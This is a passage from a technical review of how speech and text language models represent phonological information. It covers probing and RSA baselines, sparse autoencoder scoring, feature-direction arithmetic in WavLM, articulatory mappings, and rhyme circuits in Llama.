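|---|---|---|
| Probe, single frames | Clear gap | Scores close together |
| RSA, single frames | Low scores, little gap | Low scores, little gap |
| Probe, whole utterances | Clear gap | Clear gap |
| RSA, whole utterances | Clear gap | Clear gap |

RSA on single frames therefore failed on all three networks. A standard formula shows how the cause that Chrupała and colleagues suspect, a shortage of pairs with the same phoneme, could produce such low scores. When one of two variables can only be "same" or "different", their correlation is

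r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

Here m₁ is the average similarity of frames with the same phoneme, m₀ is that of frames with different phonemes, s is the standard deviation of all the similarities, and q is the share of pairs with the same phoneme. If m₁ is one standard deviation higher than m₀, r is 0.50 when half of the pairs have the same phoneme, but 0.22 when only 5% do. The lower score would reflect how the researchers drew the pairs, and the same effect would shrink any gap between the scores of trained and untrained networks. ABX avoids the problem because every triple contains one matching pair and one mismatching pair.

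The probe on single frames failed on the recurrent networks for a different reason, since it worked on the transformer. A recurrent layer computes each frame's vector from the layer below and its own previous vector. Even with random weights, each layer recombines the sound and adds a little of what came just before. This makes phonemes easier for a linear probe to pick out, so the untrained recurrent networks did better in their higher layers. A transformer layer with random weights mixes in frames from the whole utterance, so its vectors are close to random, and the untrained transformer's scores stayed flat from layer to layer. Both recurrent networks behaved alike despite their different tasks, which also suggests that the architecture was the cause.

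The clear gaps for whole utterances may overstate how much the network learned. Chrupała and colleagues explain that averaging an untrained recurrent network's vectors over time gives something close to zero. Most of the phoneme information that the probe found in single frames is lost in the average. Part of the gap may therefore arise because averaging damages the untrained network's representations more than the trained network's. The single-frame probe might fairly measure something narrower, namely how much training adds to what a linear classifier can read from one frame.

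Their criterion also assumes that training should make a large difference. This is plausible for an accurate recogniser like the transformer, but less so for one that gets a quarter of its words wrong or for a network that only has to match captions to pictures.

With the picture-matching network, there is another possible explanation for a high RSA score. Captions with similar phonemes tend to contain the same words and so describe similar pictures. A layer that represented only the pictures would still correlate with the phonemes. To check this, Chrupała and colleagues predicted the phonological similarity of captions from the similarity of their pictures, then added the network's similarities and measured how far the error fell:

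partial R² = (error with pictures only − error with pictures and network) / error with pictures only

The network's similarities still helped substantially, so the pictures weren't the whole explanation. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, use a related method to address a different confound. A network that represents phonemes well will tell most words apart even if it doesn't represent words as such. Huo and Dunbar therefore remove from each representation the part that phonemes can predict and test whether the remainder still distinguishes words. In the later layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, it does so reasonably well.

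Chrupała and colleagues tentatively recommend always reporting results for a randomly initialised copy of the network, using more than one method, and using whole-utterance methods alongside probes on single frames. Most of their scores on untrained networks were well above zero, which supports the first recommendation however one interprets the gaps.

### Choosing what to compare with

Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models with two kinds of untrained network, one with random weights scaled to match the trained ones and one with the models' real starting weights. The rescaled networks came closer to the trained networks on standard SAE scores. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights matters, because training changes it. A researcher who compares a trained network only with its real starting weights may therefore mistake an effect of weight size for an effect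 of learning.

A random network is also a weak baseline for claims about speech in particular. Any network trained on sound will probably learn to register loudness and pitch, which could help a probe even if the network has learned nothing about language. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six networks on 831 hours of Dutch and compared them with a wav2vec 2.0 model that another team had trained on 900 hours of non-speech audio.

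| Comparison | What it shares with the trained speech model | What a higher score for the speech model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common label | How often each label occurs | The representation contains some information about the label |
| Acoustic measurements | The sound | The network makes the label easier to read |
| The same network with random weights | The sound and the architecture | Training matters |
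| A similar network trained on other sounds | The sound, the architecture and general learning about audio | Training on speech matters |

De Heer Kloots and colleagues avoided probes because earlier work had found that they respond weakly to small changes during training. Instead they measured how tightly the representations of each phone cluster. For each phone token, let a be its average distance to others with the same label and b its average distance to the nearest other category:

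silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all tokens is near 0 if the labels are unrelated to the clusters and near 1 if every category is compact and well separated. Before measuring, they projected the vectors onto the dimensions that best separate the labelled categories. This step uses the labels and could create some separation by itself, but it could do the same for the comparison network. They used test recordings from only one speaker, so differences between voices could not affect the result.

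### Scoring a dictionary

*AudioSAE* applies dictionary learning to speech on a larger scale than earlier work. It trains SAEs on every layer of HuBERT and of the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each SAE has 6,144 latents, of which about 50 are active in a typical frame.

*AudioSAE* reports that over half of the latents recur when the SAE is retrained from different random weights, but in HuBERT the share varies widely by layer. Two latents count as a match if the frames on which both fire make up more than half of the frames on which either fires. On recordings of read speech, 52% of latents recurred in layer 12 and 70% in layer 10, compared with 29% in layer 4 and 7% in layer 1.

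The phoneme check starts with a forced aligner, which labels the frames of 1,000 recordings with phonemes. A latent receives a phoneme as its label if that phoneme accounts for more than half of the frames on which the latent fires. On another 1,000 recordings, a frame counts as correct if at least one active latent has the right label. By this measure, Whisper's final layer scored 0.92 and HuBERT's scored 0.89.

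This rule is generous. If latents labelled /m/, /n/ and /s/ are all active during an [m], the frame counts as correct, although two of the three labels are wrong. A match becomes more likely as more labelled latents are active at once. If 50 active latents had labels drawn at random from 39 phonemes, at least one would match in 1 − (38/39)⁵⁰ ≈ 73% of frames. With ten, the figure would be 23%. The real labels aren't random, since each had to fit most of its latent's firings, so the SAEs have clearly found something related to phonemes. But it is hard to judge how much they have found, because the scores of 0.92 and 0.89 appear without a chance level. A researcher could estimate the chance level by shuffling the labels among the latents and repeating the test, and could also run the test on an SAE trained on an untrained HuBERT.

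In the other test, erasing the spoken letter "A" required removing 1,152 latents. The test used recordings of five speakers saying the names of English letters. *AudioSAE* ranks the latents by how well each separates "A" from the other vowel letters, removes them in that order, and retrains a classifier after each removal. The classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the latents were gone, so the removal was somewhat selective.

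The figure of 1,152 depends strongly on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, 160 to 400 removals were enough. *AudioSAE* prefers the version without the penalty because it leaves the classifier free to use any remaining information. But that classifier had more latents than training recordings, and the paper reports that it was numerically unstable. The same five speakers also appear in both the training and the test recordings, so the classifier could have relied on cues peculiar to one of them. In most accents of English, the name of the letter "A" also glides from roughly [e] to roughly [i], so a good dictionary would probably need at least two latents for it.

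Identifying a vowel took far fewer latents than erasing it. When latents were added back one at a time, starting with the best, the classifier needed only one or two to recognise a vowel with high accuracy. Erasing "A" takes more because the sound also affects pitch, timing and neighbouring resonances, and every latent that carries any information about these has to be removed. The 1,152 removals are therefore weak evidence about whether the SAE has a good latent for the vowel.

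### What if a phoneme has no latent of its own?

Scoring an SAE by looking for one latent per phoneme would penalise several kinds of dictionary that are reasonable or even better.

The clearest case is a latent that matches a feature perfectly but scores poorly against phonemes. Suppose the 100 nasal frames in the invented example are 45 frames of [n], 40 of [m] and 15 of [ŋ], and a latent fires on exactly those frames. Its F1 is 1 against PanPhon's nasal column but 0.62 against the phoneme /n/, where its precision is only 0.45. The labelling rule in *AudioSAE* would give it no label, because no phoneme accounts for more than half of its firings. A dictionary made entirely of latents like this would fail the phoneme test, even though a few features together identify each phoneme.

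The opposite problem arises when latents are finer than phonemes. One latent might respond to the silent closure of a [p] and another to its release, which TIMIT also labels separately. Or one might respond to the aspirated p of "pit" and another to the plain p of "spit", a correct distinction that phoneme labels omit. If five latents each cover a different fifth of a phoneme's frames and never fire elsewhere, each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. Counting the phoneme as present whenever any of the five fires gives an F1 of 1.

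A fairer test would compare latents with phones, phonemes and features, and would allow small groups of latents to count together, though both allowances give the SAE more chances to match something by luck. The test should also report the match in both directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the closest true feature and average the scores. An SAE with a thousand good latents for nasality and nothing else would score well. Finding the best latent for each feature would reveal that voicing was missing.

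### The best of 6,144

In the invented example, a latent that fires on 90 random frames out of 1,000 will hit nine nasal frames on average, for an F1 of about 0.09. But a researcher looking for a nasality latent picks the one that scores best. If all 6,144 latents fire at random, the best of them will typically hit about 20 nasal frames, for an F1 of 0.21.

Real speech makes this worse because neighbouring frames are alike, so a latent tends to fire for several in a row. Suppose nasals and latent firings both come in blocks of five frames, so the recording contains 200 blocks, of which 20 are nasal, and each latent fires on 18. The best of 6,144 random latents will typically fire on seven nasal blocks, for an F1 of 0.37. An F1 of 0.84 is still far above what luck would produce, but an F1 of 0.4 might not be.

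Trying several thresholds gives a latent more chances to match a label by luck. When *AudioSAE* looks for latents that match labels such as "laughter", it tests each latent at a series of thresholds and accepts it if its F1 exceeds 0.5 at any of them. The best latent for whispered speech reached 0.6. SAEs for 12 layers contain 73,728 latents in total, so the search is large even without counting the thresholds. The significance of the 0.6 score depends on how many separate whispered recordings there were and on what the same search finds when the labels are wrong.

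Researchers can deal with this kind of luck in two ways. They can choose the latent and the threshold on some speakers and report F1 on others, where a latent that scored well by chance falls back to the average. Or they can shift all the labels along the recording by a random amount and repeat the whole search to find the best F1 that arises by chance. Shuffling single frames instead would make the chance level look too low, because it breaks up the blocks of labels that shifting keeps intact.

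Neither remedy shows that the SAE learned anything useful. With enough random directions, some will line up with nasality by chance, and they will keep doing so for new speakers because nasality affects the network's vectors. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests for this on language models by training SAEs with some parts fixed at, or kept near, their random starting values. One version fixes the directions in the dictionary, another fixes what makes each latent fire, and a third limits how far the directions can move. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and automatic explanation (0.87 against 0.90), and matched them on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The third version can still learn a lot, because its directions need only keep a cosine of 0.8 with their starting points, which leaves plenty of room to move in a space of about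 2,000 dimensions.

The same baselines would suit speech, where the feature table allows a more specific comparison. If an SAE with random directions has a latent that detects nasality with an F1 of 0.80, a trained SAE's 0.84 is only a small improvement.

### Readable but unused

All these scores compare a network's representations with labels, and none involves the network's own output. A supervised probe is especially easy to overinterpret because it is trained to find any combination of numbers that separates the researcher's categories, whether or not later layers use it.

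*Beyond Decodability* (2026) shows that a probe can easily read a property from a layer even if that property accounts for very little of the layer's variation. The paper reverses the usual procedure by predicting the representation from known properties of the speech and measuring how much each property contributes. In a network tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still read phonetic information from the top layers with fair accuracy, but that information contributed almost nothing to reconstructing them. The same was true of the speaker's identity in a network tuned for speech recognition. However, a property that accounts for little of the variation may still matter a great deal to the network's output.

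*Represented but Ignored* (2026) uses interventions to test whether models that take speech as input and answer questions in text use the prosody (the melody, rhythm and stress of speech) they represent. A probe could read prosody from a late layer, but the models' answers reflected only part of what the probe found. When the researchers pushed the representation towards the average for one prosodic category, the answers moved towards that category. So the models could respond to this information but underused it without the intervention. Changing the answers with a strong enough intervention shows that the representation can affect them, but doesn't show that the network relies on it in ordinary use.

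*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) found a weaker connection for emotion. It separated the part of a representation that lines up with the final step, where the model chooses its answer, from emotional information outside that part. Replacing the first part with its counterpart from another recording changed the answers much more than replacing the second, even though a probe could read emotion from the second part in new recordings. The researchers also checked that the effect wasn't weak just because the change was too small.

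## What do speech models turn out to encode?

In 2017, Alishahi and colleagues decoded phonemes from every recurrent layer of their picture-matching network. They also tested it on 34,288 triples of syllables such as "be", "me" and "my", where the vector for "my" should be closer to "me" than to "be" because of the shared /m/. The expected pair was closer in 72% of the triples using standard acoustic measurements, and in 84% using the second recurrent layer. When they arranged the phonemes in a tree by the distances between their average vectors, the branches mostly matched textbook classes such as plosives and vowels, though some rounded back vowels appeared beside /b/ and /g/. Their network was trained on synthetic speech. Researchers now study much larger models trained on real recordings, and they focus more on how the representations are organised than on whether phonemes can be decoded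 from them.

### Adding and subtracting phones

Choi and colleagues have tested this organisation most fully, with their sums of phones. The sum [b] = [d] − [t] + [p] expresses two parallels at once:

[b] − [p] = [d] − [t] (voicing)

[b] − [d] = [p] − [t] (place of articulation)

Choi and colleagues use 236 quadruplets, or sets of four phones, for English and 468 for VoxAngeles. In some quadruplets, the phones differ in several features at once. The researchers appear to count each group of four phones four times, once with each phone as the target, so the English quadruplets probably come from 59 different groups.

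For each quadruplet, they computed the cosine similarity between the target and the sum, and averaged it over many random recordings of the four phones. They then compared this average with two baselines. The upper baseline is the similarity between two different recordings of [b], since a sum should not resemble [b] more than another [b] does. The lower one is the similarity between [b] and a randomly chosen other phone. A quadruplet succeeds if its average lies clearly between the two. These are the success rates at each model's best layer:

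| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs (a compact summary of the spectrum) | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram (energy in each frequency band) | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows involve no learning, and comparing the models with them makes the models look better than they should. When Choi and colleagues cut each phone out of the recording before computing the MFCCs, the success rate rose to 67% on English and 50% on the other languages. Those rates are higher than wav2vec 2.0's on both sets and HuBERT's on the other languages. Choi and colleagues also did not test untrained copies of the models, so the figures don't separate the effect of training from the effect of architecture.

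The test is easier to pass than it looks from the equation, because most of the phones in the lower baseline are nothing like [b]. Suppose the imaginary network with a separate slot for each of 43 phones also has one component shared by the six stops, so that any two stops have a similarity of 0.3 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. This network has no voicing direction, and [d] − [t] is perpendicular to [b] − [p]. The quadruplet would still count as a success, because the similarity between [b] and [d] − [t] + [p] is 0.3 / √2.4 ≈ 0.19, while the average similarity between [b] and another phone is only 5 × 0.3 / 42 ≈ 0.04.

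Choi and colleagues also tested the differences themselves, using a method much like Dunbar and colleagues' parallelism score. The speech models again beat the spectral features, which is better evidence for shared directions, though only 36 of the English quadruplets were usable. HuBERT and WavLM do best at the final layer when the test uses sums, but the models tend to peak in the middle layers when it uses differences. Choi and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy, so any claim about where in a model the phonological structure is strongest depends on the choice of score.

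In WavLM, the sums for vowels work fairly well in the first ten layers, while those for consonants tend to work well only in later layers. Choi and colleagues suggest that this is because the cues to a consonant are spread over the neighbouring sounds. For instance, the aspirated p of "apply" affects both the vowel before it and the l after it. In line with this, success rates fell when they gave the models phones without the surrounding speech.

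### Changing a feature by degrees

In their second experiment, the one with the vocoder, Choi and colleagues tested whether a feature direction also works by degrees. They used WavLM's final layer and varied λ, the strength of the added direction. A λ of 1 adds the average difference between phones with the feature and phones without it. They resynthesised 3,000 utterances per feature, with λ drawn at random between −5 and 5, and compared the results with predictions from phonetics:

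| Feature | Acoustic measurement | Predicted change as λ rises |
|---|---|---|
| High | First formant | Falls |
| Low | First formant | Rises |
| Back | Second formant | Falls |
| Round | Second formant | Falls |
| Nasal | Width of the first formant | Falls |
| Sonorant | Ratio of regular vibration to noise | Rises |
| Strident | Average frequency of the sound's energy | Rises |
| Voice | Average frequency of the sound's energy | Falls |

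All eight measurements moved as the table predicts, both in English and in VoxAngeles languages that were not used to compute the directions. The match for nasality is weaker evidence, because Choi and colleagues themselves explain the measure by saying that nasal sounds have a *wider* first formant.

The changes were gradual. As λ for voicing rose, the vocal-fold vibration after a [b] began earlier, until it started before the lips opened. Adding the rounding direction to the [i] of "see" lowered its formants, as rounding the lips does, even though English has no front rounded vowel like the one in French "tu". The directions also reflected the recordings they came from. Rounded and unrounded vowels differ least in the first formant in TIMIT and in the third formant in VoxAngeles, and the rounding direction from each collection had its weakest effect on that formant.

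This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because a probe is trained and scored on the same kind of labels. Choi and colleagues used the labels only to compute averages. They then tested whether the result changed a physical property of the sound, which the labels don't contain, in the right direction. Directions computed in the same way from MFCCs had little or no effect on the measurements, so the procedure doesn't guarantee success.

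However, the experiment doesn't show that each direction changes only its own feature. The directions for nasal, sonorant and voice are similar, because nasals are always sonorant and sonorants are almost always voiced. Pushing a sound towards "nasal" therefore also pushes it towards "voiced". For most features, Choi and colleagues also report only one measurement.

They name three further limits. They studied few models and cannot say why these differ. They used only PanPhon's features, so they cannot tell whether a direction corresponds to a feature that defines a natural class or just to a consistent phonetic difference. They also used a single vocoder design, so some of the effects may come from the vocoder and not from WavLM.

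### Several phones in one frame

A speech model's vector for one moment also carries information about the sounds around it. In their follow-up on phonetic context, Choi and colleagues examined how it does so without mixing the sounds up. They first found that the sums work about as well, and often better, with the single 20-millisecond frame at the centre of a phone as with an average over the whole phone. They then took the same central frames and labelled them by the neighbouring phone:

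v(previous phone voiced) = mean(frames after a voiced phone) − mean(frames after a voiceless phone)

Choi and colleagues found that the directions for the previous, current and next phone are nearly perpendicular. If a model used one voicing direction for every position, its vector for the [t] in "city" could not show whether the voicing belonged to the [t] or to the vowels beside it. The features keep the same relations to one another within each position. For example, high and low always point in opposite directions. The feature vectors get shorter with distance from the current phone. The sums worked to some extent for the phones immediately before and after, but hardly ever for phones two places away.

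Near-perpendicular directions are unremarkable on their own, because two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The behaviour at phone boundaries is more informative. Choi and colleagues compared WavLM's representations of the five frames on either side of TIMIT's hand-marked boundaries with the directions for "the next phone is voiced" and "the current phone is voiced". Similarity to the first fell and similarity to the second rose, and the two curves crossed at the boundary. WavLM therefore represents the next phone, rather than the sound a fixed number of milliseconds ahead, even though it was not given the boundaries.

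Suppose an SAE latent responds when the next phone is nasal. It would be active during the vowel of "team" and inactive during the [m], so its score against PanPhon's nasal column would be close to zero even if it tracked nasality perfectly. Researchers should shift the labels by one phone in each direction before rejecting a latent for a low score.

### Recognising phones from their features

If the feature directions combine freely, a researcher should be able to use them to identify even phones without labelled examples. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* tests this. The method measures how strongly each WavLM frame points along each feature direction, then picks the phone whose PanPhon row best fits these activations. It needs labelled speech only to compute the directions. For that step, 18 TIMIT sentences (less than a minute of speech) worked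 about as well as all 4,620 in the training set.

On VoxAngeles, with the correct phone boundaries supplied, the error rate was 6.4 for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4 for phones that do not. This rate counts wrong features, so mistaking [b] for [p] adds much less to it than mistaking [b] for [i]. This scoring is lenient toward a method that works by features, but the small gap between familiar and new phones still supports the idea that the directions can be recombined.

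The method does worse when it also has to find the boundaries. Its error rate on TIMIT was then 22.9, compared with 7.2 for a version of WavLM that the same researchers retrained on TIMIT's labels. On VoxAngeles the rates were close, at 24.3 for the method and 22.4 for the retrained WavLM. The boundary finder relies partly on the information about the previous phone that Choi and colleagues found in each frame. Adding this information raised its score, out of 100, from 77.6 to 78.7 on TIMIT and from 72.7 to 73.3 on VoxAngeles, so it is usable but not very important for this task.

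### Keeping "gum" apart from "mug"

A much smaller network seems to handle position differently. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a recurrent network that reads a word as a sequence of phoneme symbols, without audio, and then repeats it. A single state of 256 numbers has to hold the whole word, including the order of its phonemes, since "gum" and "mug" contain the same three.

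Csordás and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that such networks use an "onion" code, in which the direction of a phoneme's contribution to the state gives its identity and the size gives its position, with earlier phonemes contributing more. Momeni and colleagues found that the contributions do shrink along the word, but that their direction also turns gradually. They call this a "spiral" code. To compare the two, they edited the stored word:

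new state = old state + (adjustment for position p) × (new phoneme − old phoneme)

For example, they changed the third-to-last phoneme's neighbour in a stored word such as "ant" so that the network should repeat "ast". They also tried a method that assumes a separate subspace for each position. The table shows how often the network produced exactly the intended word:

| Assumption about position | Target is a made-up word | Target is a real word |
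|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 10% |
| Subspaces that each cover two positions | 17% | 23% |
| Onion | 63% | 90% |
| Spiral | 72% | 93% |

The edits change the network's output, so unlike the experiments on WavLM, they support the claim that the network uses the information it encodes. The spiral's accuracy on made-up words rose to 87% when Momeni and colleagues left out targets containing three-phoneme sequences that never occurred in training. The way the network encodes position therefore depends on the sound patterns of English.

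The failure of separate subspaces in the word repeater need not contradict the result for WavLM, because the two networks face different tasks. A WavLM frame has about a thousand numbers and carries mainly the current phone and its neighbours, whereas the word repeater has to fit every phoneme of a word into 256 numbers. Csordás and colleagues saw the same failure in their smallest recurrent networks, so size may be the reason. Unlike the symbols, the recordings also give a model acoustic traces of neighbouring sounds.

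Momeni and colleagues then looked for the same code in the brain, using recordings from 59 electrodes over the auditory cortex of nine patients who listened to 152 short sentences. The change in activity from one phoneme to the next was smaller later in a word (correlation with position −0.38), even among phonemes that were about equally predictable. This fits both the onion and the spiral, and the recordings contained too few repetitions to test for a rotation. The recordings also don't show that the brain uses the size of the response to keep track of position.

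### Phones, phonemes or words?

Choi and colleagues labelled their recordings with phones, so their results don't show whether a model also groups phones into phonemes. In 2023, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, tried to separate the two levels with the English stops. The b of "beak" often sounds much like the unaspirated p of "speak", so the same recordings can have two sets of labels:

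| Labels | "peak" | "speak" | "beak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By phone | Aspirated | Unaspirated | Unaspirated |
| By phoneme | /p/ | /p/ | /b/ |

They trained one probe for each set of labels, using one speaker's recordings of about 36,000 real and invented words. A probe could find the /p/ of "speak" just by detecting the s before it, so they added a third category of other sounds that follow s, as in "skill" and "snow", which the probe had to distinguish from the other two.

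Both probes scored nearly perfectly on a HuBERT model trained on speech. They did almost as well on one trained on other kinds of audio, and worse but still above chance on an untrained one. The speech-trained model's advantage became clear when Martin and colleagues compressed the representations to 16 dimensions or fewer. In its earlier layers, the probes then recovered phoneme labels more accurately than phone labels.

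This doesn't settle which level HuBERT represents. A network that keeps the three stops apart can pass both tests, because a probe can join any two of three separate clusters. The phoneme labels were also easier to read than the phone labels in the untrained network, which cannot have learned the phonemes of English. Martin and colleagues suspect that their speaker pronounces the b of "beak" and the p of "speak" differently, which would make the phone labels artificially hard to predict.

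Phonemes don't account for everything the models represent about words. Huo and Dunbar subtracted from each frame roughly the average vector for its phoneme, then trained a probe to pick the right word out of 8,217. At the best layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, the probe was still right a little over 90% of the time. They then removed the information about each phoneme together with both its neighbours. Accuracy dropped substantially for words of three to six phonemes, but stayed well above the 50% or so that someone would achieve by knowing the three phonemes and always guessing the most common word that contains them.

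The removal was incomplete. In most of HuBERT's layers, a probe could still identify the phoneme in 27% to 29% of frames, compared with 11.6% for always guessing the most common one. In the output of HuBERT's first stage, accuracy rose from 46% to 78%. A likely reason is that the amount subtracted depends on the correct label, so the subtraction can add information about the label to what remains. The 50% comparison allows for this, since it assumes full knowledge of the three phonemes. But as Huo and Dunbar acknowledge, a model that encoded five or six consecutive phonemes could also pass the test without treating words as units.

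### Movements of the mouth

Researchers can also check speech models against measured movements. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of Vocal Tract Articulation in Self-Supervised Learning of Speech*, used recordings from sensors on the lips, the lower front teeth and three points on the tongue. The height and the front-to-back position of each sensor give 12 numbers per moment. For each of eight speakers, they fitted a linear map from a model's representations to these positions:

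positions ≈ W × representation + b

On new sentences, WavLM's predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the measured positions. With HuBERT, five minutes of recordings per speaker were enough to reach a correlation of 0.77. Models that predicted the movements well also tended to rank high on a general benchmark of speech tasks (a rank correlation of 0.93).

*Self-Supervised Models of Speech Infer Universal Articulatory Kinematics* (Cho, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023) extended this to 62 speakers of English, Mandarin or Italian, and to models trained on English, Mandarin, Korean, French or Dutch. The average correlation was above 0.8 whichever language the model had learned from, compared with 0.66 for acoustic measurements. The training language had a slight effect. For native English speakers, English models scored 0.019 higher than Mandarin ones, but for people from China speaking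 English there was no clear difference. *emg2speech* (2025) reports that speech models' representations also map linearly onto features of muscles' electrical activity.

Cho, Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the models infer how the mouth moves, but the correlations support the weaker claim that a linear map can recover the movements. The models' advantage over acoustic measurements may come partly from context, because a model's vector draws on the surrounding speech while the measurements describe one short moment. The sensors don't track the vocal folds or the soft palate, which lets air into the nose, so the evidence from movements doesn't bear on voicing or nasality, the least disputed features. It bears mainly on vowel height and place of articulation, and it is especially useful for place, where the feature systems differ most.

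### Why do the models differ?

The evidence is most consistent for WavLM. The sums, the resynthesis and the recognition of new phones all indicate that it represents many phonological features by degrees, along directions that different sounds share. These results don't show that WavLM uses the features. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 match the feature table less consistently, and researchers can explain only some of the differences.

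Information about phonemes fades in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 but not in those of HuBERT. Both models learn by predicting categories for hidden stretches of sound. wav2vec 2.0 learns its categories during training, while HuBERT starts with clusters of acoustic measurements. After a full round of training, researchers cluster HuBERT's representations to make new categories and train a fresh model on them. The training objectives also differ, since wav2vec 2.0 only has to distinguish the right category from a sample of wrong ones.

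*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) separates these two factors. Huo and Dunbar trained HuBERT with its own objective and with that of wav2vec 2.0, for two rounds each. The objective made little difference. After one round, both versions lost phoneme information in their last layers, as wav2vec 2.0 does, and after two rounds both kept most of it. Training wav2vec 2.0 for as long as two rounds of HuBERT did not help, so the improvement comes from the new categories used in the second round rather than from the extra training. They tested only the smaller versions of these models, whereas Choi and colleagues used the large ones.

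Choi and colleagues' measure of success also puts wav2vec 2.0 at a disadvantage. In the model's later layers, nearly all vectors point the same way, so every similarity is close to 1 and the two baselines barely differ.

HuBERT's much lower success rate on other languages remains unexplained. WavLM has a similar training objective but did as well on them as on English. WavLM was also trained to handle noisy recordings, and its training data included spontaneous speech as well as audiobooks, but Choi and colleagues cannot tell whether either of these explains the difference. Training on more languages is evidently not enough, since XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, was worse than the English-only WavLM at finding phone boundaries in VoxAngeles.

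## Do models that never hear speech match the description?

A speech model gets part of phonology from the audio, but a text-only language model gets no sound. It receives a list of tokens and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. The embeddings start out random, so the one for "pit" is at first no more like the one for "bit" than the one for "cloud". If the embeddings for "pit" and "bit" end up similar because the words sound alike, the model must have learned this from text, for example from spelling, rhymes in poems, or phrases such as "an hour".

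Nobody trains these models to predict phonological features, so a match with the description is informative. But their training text probably includes pronouncing dictionaries and phonology textbooks, so they may have memorised parts of the description. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) asked language models for the romanised pronunciation of 5,345 Chinese characters, and the models generally did better than people. It also rewrote well-known four-character idioms with other characters that sound the same, which turns the idioms into nonsense, and asked for the originals. People got nearly all of them right, while the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did much worse. A model can therefore give a word's correct pronunciation but still be poor at using it to solve a problem, so a good test should be one that a model can't pass by recalling memorised entries.

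### Sound or spelling?

Yue and colleagues chose Chinese partly because alphabetic spelling reveals so much about pronunciation. A model of English could match much of the phonological description just by tracking letters. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that regular spelling is a property of the writing system, so an overlap between tokens and sounds need not mean that a model processes sounds.

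*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the English words "a" and "an" to separate sound from spelling. The choice between them depends on the next sound, not the next letter, so we write "an hour" but "a university". Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of about 9,000 tokens whose first letter and first sound are both vowels or both consonants, such as "apple" and "banana". They then tested it only on exceptions such as "hour", "honor", "one" and "unique". A rule based on the first letter would get all of these wrong. The classifier got 41 of 41 right in a Llama model, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model.

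They also tested whether the models use this information. They made up new tokens by drawing random embeddings that resemble those of real words, and then set how far each one points along the classifier's direction d:

new embedding = random embedding without its d part + αd

The models had to translate a Chinese sentence containing the made-up token into English, starting from "I saw". Chinese has no equivalent of the choice between "a" and "an". As α rose from the typical value for consonants to the typical value for vowels, all three models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an". They cannot have memorised the right article for the token, because it did not exist during training.

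It is less clear that d represents a property of sounds. Kim and Lee labelled the tokens by how they occur with "a" and "an" in Wikipedia, so the models could have learned a class of "words that follow *an*" from the same kind of evidence, without connecting it to vowels. Such a class would resemble the "goat" feature in Boersma and colleagues' toy language, which matched a phonetic property but had a different source. Consistent with this, Kim and Lee found that the effect did not carry over to explicit questions about how words sound. Many phonologists would still accept the class as real, because its members take part in a pattern together.

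### How a Llama model finds rhymes

Rhyme involves many more sounds than the choice of article does. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo studied how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produces rhymes. They first trained a linear probe to predict which of 44 English phonemes a word contains, using only the word's embedding of 2,048 numbers. The probe predicted the correct phonemes for about 96% of single-token words. A probe of the same kind got 42% with random embeddings.

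The 42% is surprisingly high, since random embeddings contain nothing about the words. One possible reason is that the researchers tested the probe on words it had already seen in training. It has 2,048 weights for each phoneme, enough to memorise a good deal, and the paper doesn't say whether they tested it on new words. If they didn't, part of the 96% comes from memorisation too. The probe could also have relied on spelling, and the researchers did not check for this by testing irregular words separately, as Kim and Lee did.

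Their next experiment is better evidence, because it changes what the model writes. They asked the model for words that rhyme with a given word and edited that word's embedding E. The probe's weights for each phoneme form a vector, so they subtracted the vector for the word's own vowel and added the vector for another:

new E = E + c × (new vowel − old vowel)

For "leet", whose vowel is /i/, the model at first produced words with /i/. As c grew, it tended to switch to words with /ɛ/, the vowel of "bet". The paper gives examples of this but no success rate.

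McLaughlin and colleagues then looked for the part of the model that carries the sound from the given word to the position where the model produces the rhyme. In a transformer, attention heads do this kind of copying. They ran the model on two prompts, one asking for a rhyme with "clean" (the model's answer is "keen") and one for a rhyme with "track" ("back"). They copied the activity of one component at a time from one run into the other and measured how far this moved the model's preference from one answer towards the other, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. One head in layer 12 scored 0.48, averaged over many such pairs. The next best component scored 0.19, and the average across components was 0.002.

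To see what this head contributes, the researchers converted its output into the tokens it makes more likely. For "plush" these included an Arabic token pronounced "sh", and for "clean" a Hindi one pronounced "een". Shared letters cannot explain a match between different scripts, though the model may have learned these correspondences from transliterated names. The researchers also inspected 100 words by hand, calling the head's output coherent if at least five of its top ten tokens sounded like the rhyme. The model found a correct rhyme for 55 of the words, and the head's output was coherent for all 55. It was also coherent for 25 of the 45 words where the model failed, so the head seems to help but not be enough by itself.

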